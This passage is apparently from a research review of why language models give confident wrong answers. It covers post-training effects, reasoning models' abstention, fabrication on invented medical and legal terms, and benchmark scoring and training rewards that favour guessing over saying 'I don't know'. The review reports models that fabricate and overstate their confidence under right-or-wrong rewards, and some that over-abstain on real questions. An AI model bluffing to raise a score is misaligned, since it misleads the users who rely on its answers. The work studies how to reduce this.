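This pattern is weak evidence about post-training. Correct answers had the same late increase, and so did the base model's few confident errors, because the researchers selected all these answers for their high final confidence. The paper is also inconsistent about when the base and post-trained models diverge. Both remain uncertain until the last layers according to the main text, but according to an appendix, the post-trained model was already much less uncertain at layer 16.

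Confident errors also tended to recur. When the researchers generated ten more answers to each question with moderate randomness, 68% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 72% of Qwen3-8B's persisted. The right answer appeared in only about 7% of Mistral-7B's new attempts and about 6% of Qwen3-8B's. Some of this repetition is expected, because the researchers chose errors to which the model gave a high probability, and a model is likely to repeat such answers. Asking again exposed DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays, but it will often fail to expose a confident error.

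Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, scored 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones in base models, but only 0.51, barely above chance, in post-trained ones. The paper doesn't break these scores down by model or make clear which answers they cover. If they cover only confident answers, a score near chance is less surprising, because repeated answers would vary little whether they were right or wrong. Among confident answers, the spread of probability in the final layer still separated right from wrong, with scores of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B.

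### How much of the increase comes from post-training

The main comparison prompted base models with worked examples and post-trained models with questions in the chat format their developers recommend. The researchers also tested three post-trained models without the chat format to isolate its effect.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, no chat format | Increase without chat format |
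|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 13.7 times |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 6.0 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 4.1 times |

The paper's introduction gives the increase without the chat format as 4.1 to 6.0 times, which leaves out the larger figure for Mistral-7B. The base models received an instruction to answer with only a name, followed by two worked examples. The post-trained models tested without the chat format received neither, although the introduction describes their prompts as identical to those for the base models.

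The paper attributes most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters, but by its own counts, removing the chat format eliminated about 49% of the increase for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. Post-training is still the likely cause, since it teaches a model how to respond to a chat format, but the amount of overconfidence depends heavily on whether the question is in that format.

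The post-trained models in the main comparison were also less accurate. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 41.6%, but this explains little of the rise in confident wrong answers. The number of wrong answers rose by only 22%, while the share of them that were confident rose from 0.9% to 10.5%.

More seriously, the paper's results conflict. In an appendix on the same two question sets, Mistral-7B's accuracy rises after post-training, from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. The counts of confident errors also differ between tables, even for the same base model. Every version of the counts shows a large increase after post-training, so the increase is more credible than any exact figure for its size.

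The study did not test the largest commercial models, so its results may not apply to them. Among the models it tested, larger size did not clearly reduce confident errors, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made more of them than the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Limiting the gap during training

The paper's proposed remedy is to put a ceiling on β × gap. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, widening the gap no longer reduces the loss. The ceiling is lower when the original model was less certain how to begin its reply:

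ceiling = 3.8 × e^(−H / ln V)

H is the entropy of the original model's prediction for the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The ceiling is 3.8 when the model puts all its probability on one token (H = 0) and about 1.4 when every token is equally probable (H = ln V).

The researchers tested this on a version of Mistral-7B that had already been through post-training and made 1,615 confident errors. They trained it further on 3,000 pairs of replies. After one pass through the data, it made 1,630 confident errors with ordinary DPO and 1,591 with the ceiling, or 2.4% fewer. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the ceiling, or 35.3% fewer. Accuracy stayed at 47.6% with the ceiling but fell to 43.8% with ordinary DPO.

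The 35.3% reduction is therefore relative to a model that ordinary DPO had made much worse. The model trained with the ceiling made only 56 fewer confident errors than the model before this training, a reduction of about 3%. The ceiling limits the damage from prolonged preference training but does not restore the base model's calibration. It had little effect on Qwen3-8B, where ordinary DPO did not widen the top token's lead.

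### Post-training also teaches abstention

Post-training can make a model both more confident in the answers it gives and more willing to decline. The prompts in *The Alignment Paradox* asked for only a name, which gave models little opportunity to say "I don't know". Telling Qwen3-8B to say so when it was unsure removed about 75% of a sample of its confident errors, but also 35% of its right answers. The same instruction removed only 8% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 5% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Some models can therefore abstain even when their token probabilities suggest near certainty.

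Becker and colleagues found a large difference between commercial post-training and simple fine-tuning. Alibaba's fully post-trained version of its Qwen3-4B model declined 243 of the 500 requests for biographies. Versions that the researchers fine-tuned from the same base model on two standard datasets declined 1 and 4. Wikipedia supported 61% of the claims in the biographies from Alibaba's version, compared with 34% and 36% for the others. Alibaba's version wrote only about half as many biographies, but they contained more supported claims in total.

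Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training also reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which base models copy from people. Raters can recognise a popular myth more easily than a wrong birthday for someone they have never heard of. Reward models also have difficulty judging unfamiliar answers. When Kang and colleagues trained reward models on unfamiliar answers that were all correct, the models increasingly treated other unfamiliar answers as correct too.

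### Whether reasoning training weakens abstention

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them with rewards for correct final answers, which might encourage them to answer every question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One example is how much medicine to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the question omits the weight.

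Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. They often mentioned uncertainty while reasoning but still gave a definite answer, and they generally abstained even less when given more room to reason. The study also covered successive versions of Tülu 3. Post-training as a whole increased abstention, except on questions with missing context, but the final stage, reinforcement learning, reduced it. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO had increased confident errors in the same series of models, so confidence and abstention can rise together.

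Newer studies have found the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and found that they tended to do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, even though they wrote at least as much reasoning for them. It compared the models with versions that had not had reasoning training and attributed the gap to that training. The evidence on model size is mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining, but *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to abstain more reliably.

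The problem seems fairly easy to correct in some models. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) trained Qwen3 reasoning models on a single arithmetic problem with missing information. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model, instructed to abstain when appropriate. After ten small updates, the models abstained more appropriately on seven tests, including history and graduate-level science. Cases in which a model noticed the missing information but answered anyway fell almost tenfold. The models' ability to detect missing information had not changed, which suggests that they had mainly failed to act on what they detected.

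It is harder for a model to recognize that it can't answer a question about an obscure person. The question about the dog is clearly missing a weight, but a request for a stranger's birthday doesn't show whether the model ever learned the date. The tests of unanswerable questions therefore don't establish that reasoning training causes more invented birthdays. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning can help a model recall facts that it can't produce immediately. Reasoning models also differ widely in how often they abstain. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained about half the time, while o4-mini almost never did.

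## Whether overconfidence is worse on medical, legal and financial questions

The evidence so far doesn't show that post-training makes models more overconfident about medicine, law or finance than about other subjects, though a made-up drug interaction or court ruling can do far more harm than a made-up birthday. A test with more than 62,000 invented terms and names found only modest differences between medical, legal and scientific terms. The wording of the question mattered much more than its subject.

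### Three claims that need separate evidence

The idea that assistants are most overconfident where errors do the most harm combines three claims. One is that models fabricate more in medicine, law and finance than in other fields. To show this, researchers would have to ask the same models comparable questions about several fields, because a high error rate in law alone could just mean that the legal questions were hard.

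Testing the claim that models are more overconfident in these fields requires measuring their confidence as well as their accuracy. Suppose a model's average confidence is 60% on legal questions, where it gets 50% right, and 90% on questions about films, where it gets 80% right. It is wrong far more often about law, but its confidence is 10 percentage points too high in both fields.

Testing the last claim, that post-training causes the difference, also requires results for the base model. *The Alignment Paradox* compared models before and after post-training, but on general trivia rather than medical, legal or financial questions.

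Studies of a single field can't settle any of these claims. In 2024 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that legal research tools hallucinated on at least one in six test queries. Its count included answers that described the law correctly but cited a source that didn't support them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a 2026 test of legal work that gives no credit for a task if the finished documents contain a material hallucination. Neither test includes other fields for comparison. Artificial Analysis also has separate 2026 indices for finance, law and healthcare, but The Decoder reported that these measure how well models perform each industry's tasks.

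### A test with invented terms and names

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that do not exist. Any description a model gave was a fabrication, so detecting one did not require knowing a right answer.

They created 36,901 terms and 25,510 names by recombining parts of real ones. For most terms, they replaced half the words of a real term with other words from the same source or with blends of two words, producing terms such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "reversion nullius". For names, they attached a word or phrase to a common pattern, producing names such as "Octave of Florian" for a holiday.

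To check that these things did not exist, they searched for each exact phrase in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, using four styles of capitalisation. They discarded every phrase they found, which removed 28% of the 109,573 they had generated. They then removed some of the names that repeated the same pattern too often.

Some of the remaining phrases may still refer to real things. In a sample of 2,260, a model with web search identified 4.6% as real, and 6.9% had a close variant in Dolma. Leaving out either group made little difference, changing no result by more than 1.7 percentage points.

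The researchers asked four kinds of question: whether the thing exists, what it means, when it began or happened, and where. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label whether each reply was an abstention. On a sample of 120 replies, its agreement with human annotators was about as high as their agreement with each other.

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the full set. On average, they fabricated in 16.2% of replies when asked whether the thing existed, 33.4% when asked what it meant, 22.0% when asked about dates and 28.7% when asked about places. Across all four questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, at 7.3%, and Gemma 3 12B the highest, at 73.3%.

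Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, most of them only on smaller sets. The table shows how often some of these models fabricated answers when asked about 1,060 invented terms, nearly all medical or scientific.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
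| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

Larger models were not reliably better. When asked what the terms meant, Llama 3.3 70B made up information in 51% of its replies, about twice as often as the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Qwen 3 improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter version did worse.

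A low fabrication rate may partly reflect general caution. The three models that abstained most often on invented things, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more often on real, common ones. Some of those abstentions were reasonable because a common term may have no specific date or place of origin. But a model that often declines to discuss real diseases is less useful to a doctor, even if it rarely describes imaginary ones.

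Replies that decline to answer can also contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them and found false claims about related subjects in 11. Asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", for example, one model replied that no such event was widely known, then described a different incident that never happened.

### Medical and legal terms compared with others

Jung and Gonen also report results for each source of invented terms and names. The averages below, calculated from those results, give the six models equal weight.

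| Source of the invented terms or names | Number | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | All four questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms that have abbreviations | 28,347 | 16.2% | 37.1% | 24.5% |
| Diseases | 1,626 | 21.8% | 47.0% | 29.3% |
| Other medical words, including drug names | 302 | 10.1% | 22.1% | 17.7% |
| Law | 725 | 20.6% | 41.0% | 28.6% |
| Science | 5,901 | 17.6% | 36.0% | 24.8% |
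| Events, creative works and places | 25,510 | 15.8% | 32.1% | 25.1% |

Weighting each medical source by its number of terms gives a fabrication rate of 24.7% for medicine as a whole, almost the same as for science. The rate for legal terms is about 4 percentage points higher than for scientific ones, and five of the six models fabricated more about law than about science.

However, the gap between law and science is smaller than the gap between two of the medical sources. Models fabricated in 29.3% of replies about invented diseases and 17.7% of those about the other medical words. Many of the invented diseases combine familiar words, as in "hemophilia lymphoma", whereas the other words include coinages such as "Clutterine". Jung and Gonen found that models fabricated somewhat more about invented things that looked more plausible, with correlations of about 0.2. The higher rate for legal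 terms may therefore come from how their words combine rather than from their subject.

These results are evidence only about whether models fabricate more in certain fields. The researchers recorded whether a model answered, not the probability it assigned to its answer, so they did not measure overconfidence. They tested only post-trained versions, so the results can't show what post-training changed. PhantomBench also has no separate category for financial terms.

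### Models specialised in medicine or law

Developers sometimes train a general model further on medical or legal material. The extra training might help the model recognise that a term isn't real, or it might teach the model to write fluently about anything that sounds medical or legal. Jung and Gonen compared three specialised models with general counterparts on 1,102 invented medical terms and 725 invented legal terms.

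| Field | General model | Fabrication rate | Specialised model | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90.1% | MedGemma 4B | 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B | 66.8% | BioMistral 7B | 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B | 63.8% | SaulLM 7B | 89.7% |

MedGemma fabricated about half as often as its general counterpart, but the two models derived from Mistral 7B fabricated more often than theirs. Specialised training can therefore reduce or increase fabrication, and three pairs are too few to tell which is more common.

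One possible reason for the difference is how much each developer trained its model to abstain. Google made both Gemma 3 and MedGemma, while outside teams adapted Mistral 7B. Becker and colleagues found a similar gap between Alibaba's own post-trained Qwen model and their simpler fine-tuned versions, which almost never abstained. If the teams that adapted Mistral used examples that always gave an answer, their models might have learned to abstain less, though Jung and Gonen did not test this.

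They also tested each specialised model only on its own field. SaulLM may fabricate just as often about invented diseases or festivals. If so, its training would have reduced abstention in general, not specifically in law. The general Mistral model had similar rates in both fields, 66.8% for medicine and 63.8% for law.

### Hard questions with known answers

AA-Omniscience, the test of factual questions from Artificial Analysis, covers law, health, business and three other fields. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025, *AA-Omniscience*) used GPT-5 to write its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics. The questions ask for short, exact answers such as names, dates and numbers. Models answer without web search and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

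Abstentions and partly correct answers neither raise nor lower the net score, so a model that abstained on every question would score zero. That would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch.

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. But Jackson and colleagues published the results by field as a chart that scales each field separately, with green for the best model and red for the worst, so a model could be green in law and still get most legal questions wrong. Artificial Analysis scales its December 2026 results the same way. Readers can use both sets of results to compare models within a field, but not to tell which field produces the most errors.

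Unscaled scores would not settle the matter either. The researchers tested the questions on models from many leading companies to make sure the final set was hard enough, so a field's average score would depend partly on how many of its easy questions they had removed. They have published 600 of the questions but warn that this set is too small for reliable results by field.

The grading instructions also treat company figures inconsistently. An answer of $100.2 million counts as correct if a company's earnings were $100 million, but an answer of $28.1 million is only partly correct if its profit was $28 million. Neither counts as a fabrication, but the inconsistency could affect scores in business more than in fields with fewer numerical answers.

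Overall scores have risen quickly. The best was 4.8 at launch, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 by September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 in December on the harder current set of 3,000 questions, on which most models score lower than before.

A net score combines how much a model knows with how often it guesses, so more guessing can cancel out a gain in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions right, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but it also attempted 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right, up from 63.6%. As a result, the two models had the same net score. A comparison between fields would need to report knowledge and guessing separately, because a model could have equal scores in law and health but guess far more often in one of them.

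### Rare facts and questions that assume too much

Overconfidence may seem worse in medicine, law and finance because questions in these fields often concern rare facts. Jung and Gonen found that models treat rare real things much like invented ones. Eight models' abstention rates on invented things had a correlation of 0.78 with their rates on real things that appear at most 15 times in the Dolma text corpus, but only 0.31 with their rates on common real things.

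However, legal vocabulary is not especially rare. None of the real legal terms that Jung and Gonen collected appeared 15 times or fewer, so they had to leave law out of this comparison. But facts about particular cases can be rare. One example question in the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 decision of the Arkansas Supreme Court. The correct answer is Faulkner County, and the sample wrong answer is Polk County. A model that has learned a lot of law may never have learned that detail.

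None of PhantomBench's invented phrases appears in Dolma, which largely removes differences in rarity. The differences that remain between medicine, law and science are modest, which suggests that a question's field matters little when rarity is equal. Rarity is not perfectly matched, though, because an absent phrase can still contain common words.

The way people ask questions is another possible explanation. Someone who asks what a court decided in a case assumes the case exists. In PhantomBench, asking what something meant instead of whether it existed raised the average fabrication rate by about 17 percentage points, roughly four times the difference between law and science. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate for invented terms rose from 6% to 42%.

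But people who ask about films and festivals also assume that their subjects exist. This assumption would make overconfidence worse in law or medicine only if people made it more often there, or were more often wrong. A lawyer checking a citation from an unreliable document might well be wrong to assume that the cited source exists, but neither test measures how often this happens.

### A comparison that would isolate post-training

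Researchers could test whether post-training does more damage in some fields by asking a base model and its post-trained version the same questions. The questions would have to come from several fields and be equally rare.

Suppose the base model's average confidence is 3 percentage points too high on legal questions and 2 points too high on others, and post-training raises these figures to 21 and 13. Overconfidence has then risen by 18 points in law and 11 elsewhere, so post-training has added 7 points more in law than elsewhere. If the base model had started at 10 points in law, the increase there would have been 11 points, the same as elsewhere. The post-trained model would still be more overconfident about law, but post-training would not have caused the difference.

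Matching for rarity means counting how often a subject and its answer appear together, not just the subject, as the study of medical codes did. The questions should also call for similar kinds of answer, because a dose or a revenue figure has many more plausible wrong values than a yes-or-no ruling. Either all or none of the questions should presuppose that their subjects exist.

*The Alignment Paradox* found that the chat format accounted for much of the increase in confident errors, so researchers should test the post-trained version both with and without that format.

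Much of the material for such a test already exists. Jung and Gonen included OLMo-7B, which was pretrained on the same version of Dolma that they searched, so they could be sure that the invented phrases were absent from its pretraining text, at least in the forms they searched for. They tested only the post-trained version, but the base version is also public. No answer about an invented term can be right, so the researchers could compare how often each version gives an answer with high probability.

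A small difference would be hard to detect with the current number of legal terms. Suppose each version answers 725 legal questions and 725 scientific ones, and fabricates about 30% of the time. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on how much more fabrication increases in law than in science would be roughly 7 percentage points. That is larger than the 4-point difference between law and science in PhantomBench, so the test would need more legal terms or several pairs of models.

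## Scoring and rewards that favour a guess

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An invented birthday therefore never scores lower than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is a main reason fabrication persists after post-training. In experiments with small models, training with right-or-wrong rewards nearly eliminated abstentions, which supports part of the argument. There is less evidence that public tests have had this effect on commercial models, or that models would follow a better scoring rule if it were included in the question.

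### Why a guess never scores worse

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the model's expected score is p if it answers and zero if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. One of the possible answers must be right, so at least one has a probability above zero, and giving it scores higher on average than abstaining. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

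Guessing a stranger's birthday raises the expected score only slightly. A model that guessed the birthdays of 1,000 strangers would score about three points on average and state about 997 false dates, while a model that always abstained would score zero but state no false dates.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced the SimpleQA test, which was meant to avoid rewarding guesses. The test grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the paper describes an ideal model as one that does not attempt questions when it lacks confidence. But developers often report only the percentage correct. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on all 4,326 questions, first without further instructions and then with an instruction to always make a best guess.

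| | GPT-5-mini, no instruction | o4-mini, no instruction | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, so its lower score without that instruction was due to abstaining rather than to less knowledge. It had also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, since guessing on another 62% of the questions raised its share of right answers by only about 6 percentage points.

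### Popular tests that give no credit for doubt

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (repairing software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the user's problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest abstention could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, so a bluff can earn credit there too.

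Ten tests are a small sample, and most of them cover reasoning, mathematics or programming, not obscure facts. Some newer measures subtract points for errors, including AA-Omniscience and a net score in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. Kalai and colleagues doubt that special hallucination tests can outweigh the many others that reward guessing, so they want the main tests to change.

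### A penalty that makes abstention worthwhile

The standard remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L, the expected score for answering is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × L

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8. Answering is worthwhile only if the expected score is above zero, so the chance of being right, p, must be greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty.

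| Error penalty L | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

These penalties come from the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues. The 2025 version lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.

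A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

Some school and university entrance exams have long penalised wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Students are told the rule in advance, whereas most research on hallucination has applied penalties without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, which lets a model adjust to it. The right penalty depends on the situation, since an invented acronym usually does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift.

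### A test with the scoring stated

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the scoring rule in the question would make a method of reducing fabrication more attractive to developers. The method was a simple consistency check, in which a model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the software returns the first answer, and otherwise it returns "I don't know". If the stated rule has no penalty for wrong answers, abstaining is pointless, so the model instead chooses the better of its two answers.

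They ran the check on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. Each cell of the table shows the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | Scoring unstated, no penalty | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
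| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers when the scoring was unstated, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring was stated, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties.

The comparison without a penalty is not entirely like for like, because the check could abstain in one version and had to choose an answer in the other. A penalty also made the check worthwhile when the question didn't mention the penalty. When the researchers scored GPT-5's answers to these questions with a penalty of 1, the check raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28. Models also took some account of a penalty when the question stated it. At a penalty of 1, stating it raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

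The models did not adjust enough, however. They generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but without the check all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

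Smaller models seem to respond far more to being told they may abstain than to the penalty for a wrong answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, using the wording Kalai and colleagues proposed. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 scored worse than if they had always abstained.

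Moon then added one line to the prompt, telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". Average abstention at the 75% threshold rose from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed abstention, which fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although the rule requires it to rise. Some models declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one. In the worst case, this happened on 40% of the questions.

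These models may have estimated their own accuracy poorly, so Moon also tested them with the probability supplied. The prompt gave a model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to answer or abstain. The average score was 0.04, on a scale where 1 means strictly following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. A model that responded gradually around the right threshold would still have scored about 0.2. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test, but raising the threshold still barely changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions.

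The frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues did respond to the penalty, so Moon's results may not apply to the best current systems. Moon's results still show that a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model adjusts its answers to the stakes.

Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model separately whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the probability of "yes" into an estimate of accuracy, and gave only the answers whose estimate exceeded the threshold. With this method, models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, the method scored clearly better than the prompt with the added line. However, when Moon based the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which has many more obscure subjects, the method let through too many wrong answers, and at the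 75% threshold it scored worse than always abstaining.

### The same arithmetic as a training reward

Developers can also use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. In a common method called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more probable. Suppose the model writes two replies, an abstention and an invented date. If both count as failures, neither is above average, so training does not favour the abstention. If the abstention scores 0 and the invented date −1, training makes the abstention more probable.

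*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared these rewards on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. The table gives the average results for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents. The abstention rate is 100% minus the rates of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
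|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for questions the model always failed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward of 1 if right, −1 otherwise | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Reward of 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Models trained with the right-or-wrong reward were the most accurate but never declined to answer. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. These results are the best direct evidence that right-or-wrong rewards train a model to guess, though they come from small models.

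Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, this time with documents the model could consult. When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, each reward for abstaining sets a different confidence threshold for answering. The last two columns show points per 100 questions, calculated from the reported rates.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at a penalty of 1 | Score at a penalty of 3 |
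|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance and that a positive reward encourages too much abstention. But they judged the models with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, which makes 50% the ideal threshold. At a penalty of 3, the ideal threshold is 75%, and the model trained with the positive reward does best. The right amount of abstention therefore depends on how heavily errors are penalised.

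*TIAR* (2026) also criticises the fixed 50% threshold. Its reward for abstaining depends on how often the model's attempts at a question succeed, ranging from 1 when they all fail to −1 when they all succeed.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Another approach trains the model to state a probability with each answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the squared difference between that result and the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, but one given with 10% confidence earns only −0.01. If the true probability of being right is p and the model states q, then:

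expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the chance of being right, p, so overstating confidence lowers it. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives −0.27. When q equals p, the average reward is p², so a model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

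Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions with accompanying paragraphs that sometimes lacked the information needed to answer. They also tested it on six other sets, including SimpleQA. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.37 means a gap of 37 percentage points.

| Training | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Right, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
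|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model answered correctly 63% of the time on HotpotQA and its confidence was off by 37 points, which suggests it claimed near certainty about almost everything. The confidence term removed most of this error on HotpotQA but only halved the error on the other tests.

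A model's honest statement of its confidence helps when readers or software use it to discard doubtful answers. It does not in itself reduce fabrication. On HotpotQA, the two trained models gave wrong answers about equally often.

The penalty rule leads to the same reward. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) assumed that software would give an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached the threshold. They then derived the formula by averaging the resulting rewards equally over all thresholds. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends the result to unequal weights. A developer can therefore put more weight on the thresholds that matter most without letting a model gain by misstating its confidence.

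Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics. On SimpleQA, its calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. The calibration it learned on mathematics seems to have carried over to factual recall.

### When training ignores the size of the penalty

Training a model to follow a stated penalty has proved harder. Wu and colleagues first tried giving the model a random threshold with each problem and applying the matching penalty. The model largely ignored the threshold and abstained too often, even when errors carried no penalty. They blame the noise that the changing thresholds added to training.

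GRPO may be part of the problem. In its standard form, it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose a model abstains in two of eight replies and answers wrongly in the other six. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the abstentions are 0.75 above the average and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives a training signal of 1.73. With a penalty of 9, both numbers are nine times as large, so the signal is still 1.73. *EchoSpec* (2026) proves that the size of the penalty cancels out in groups that contain only abstentions and wrong answers.

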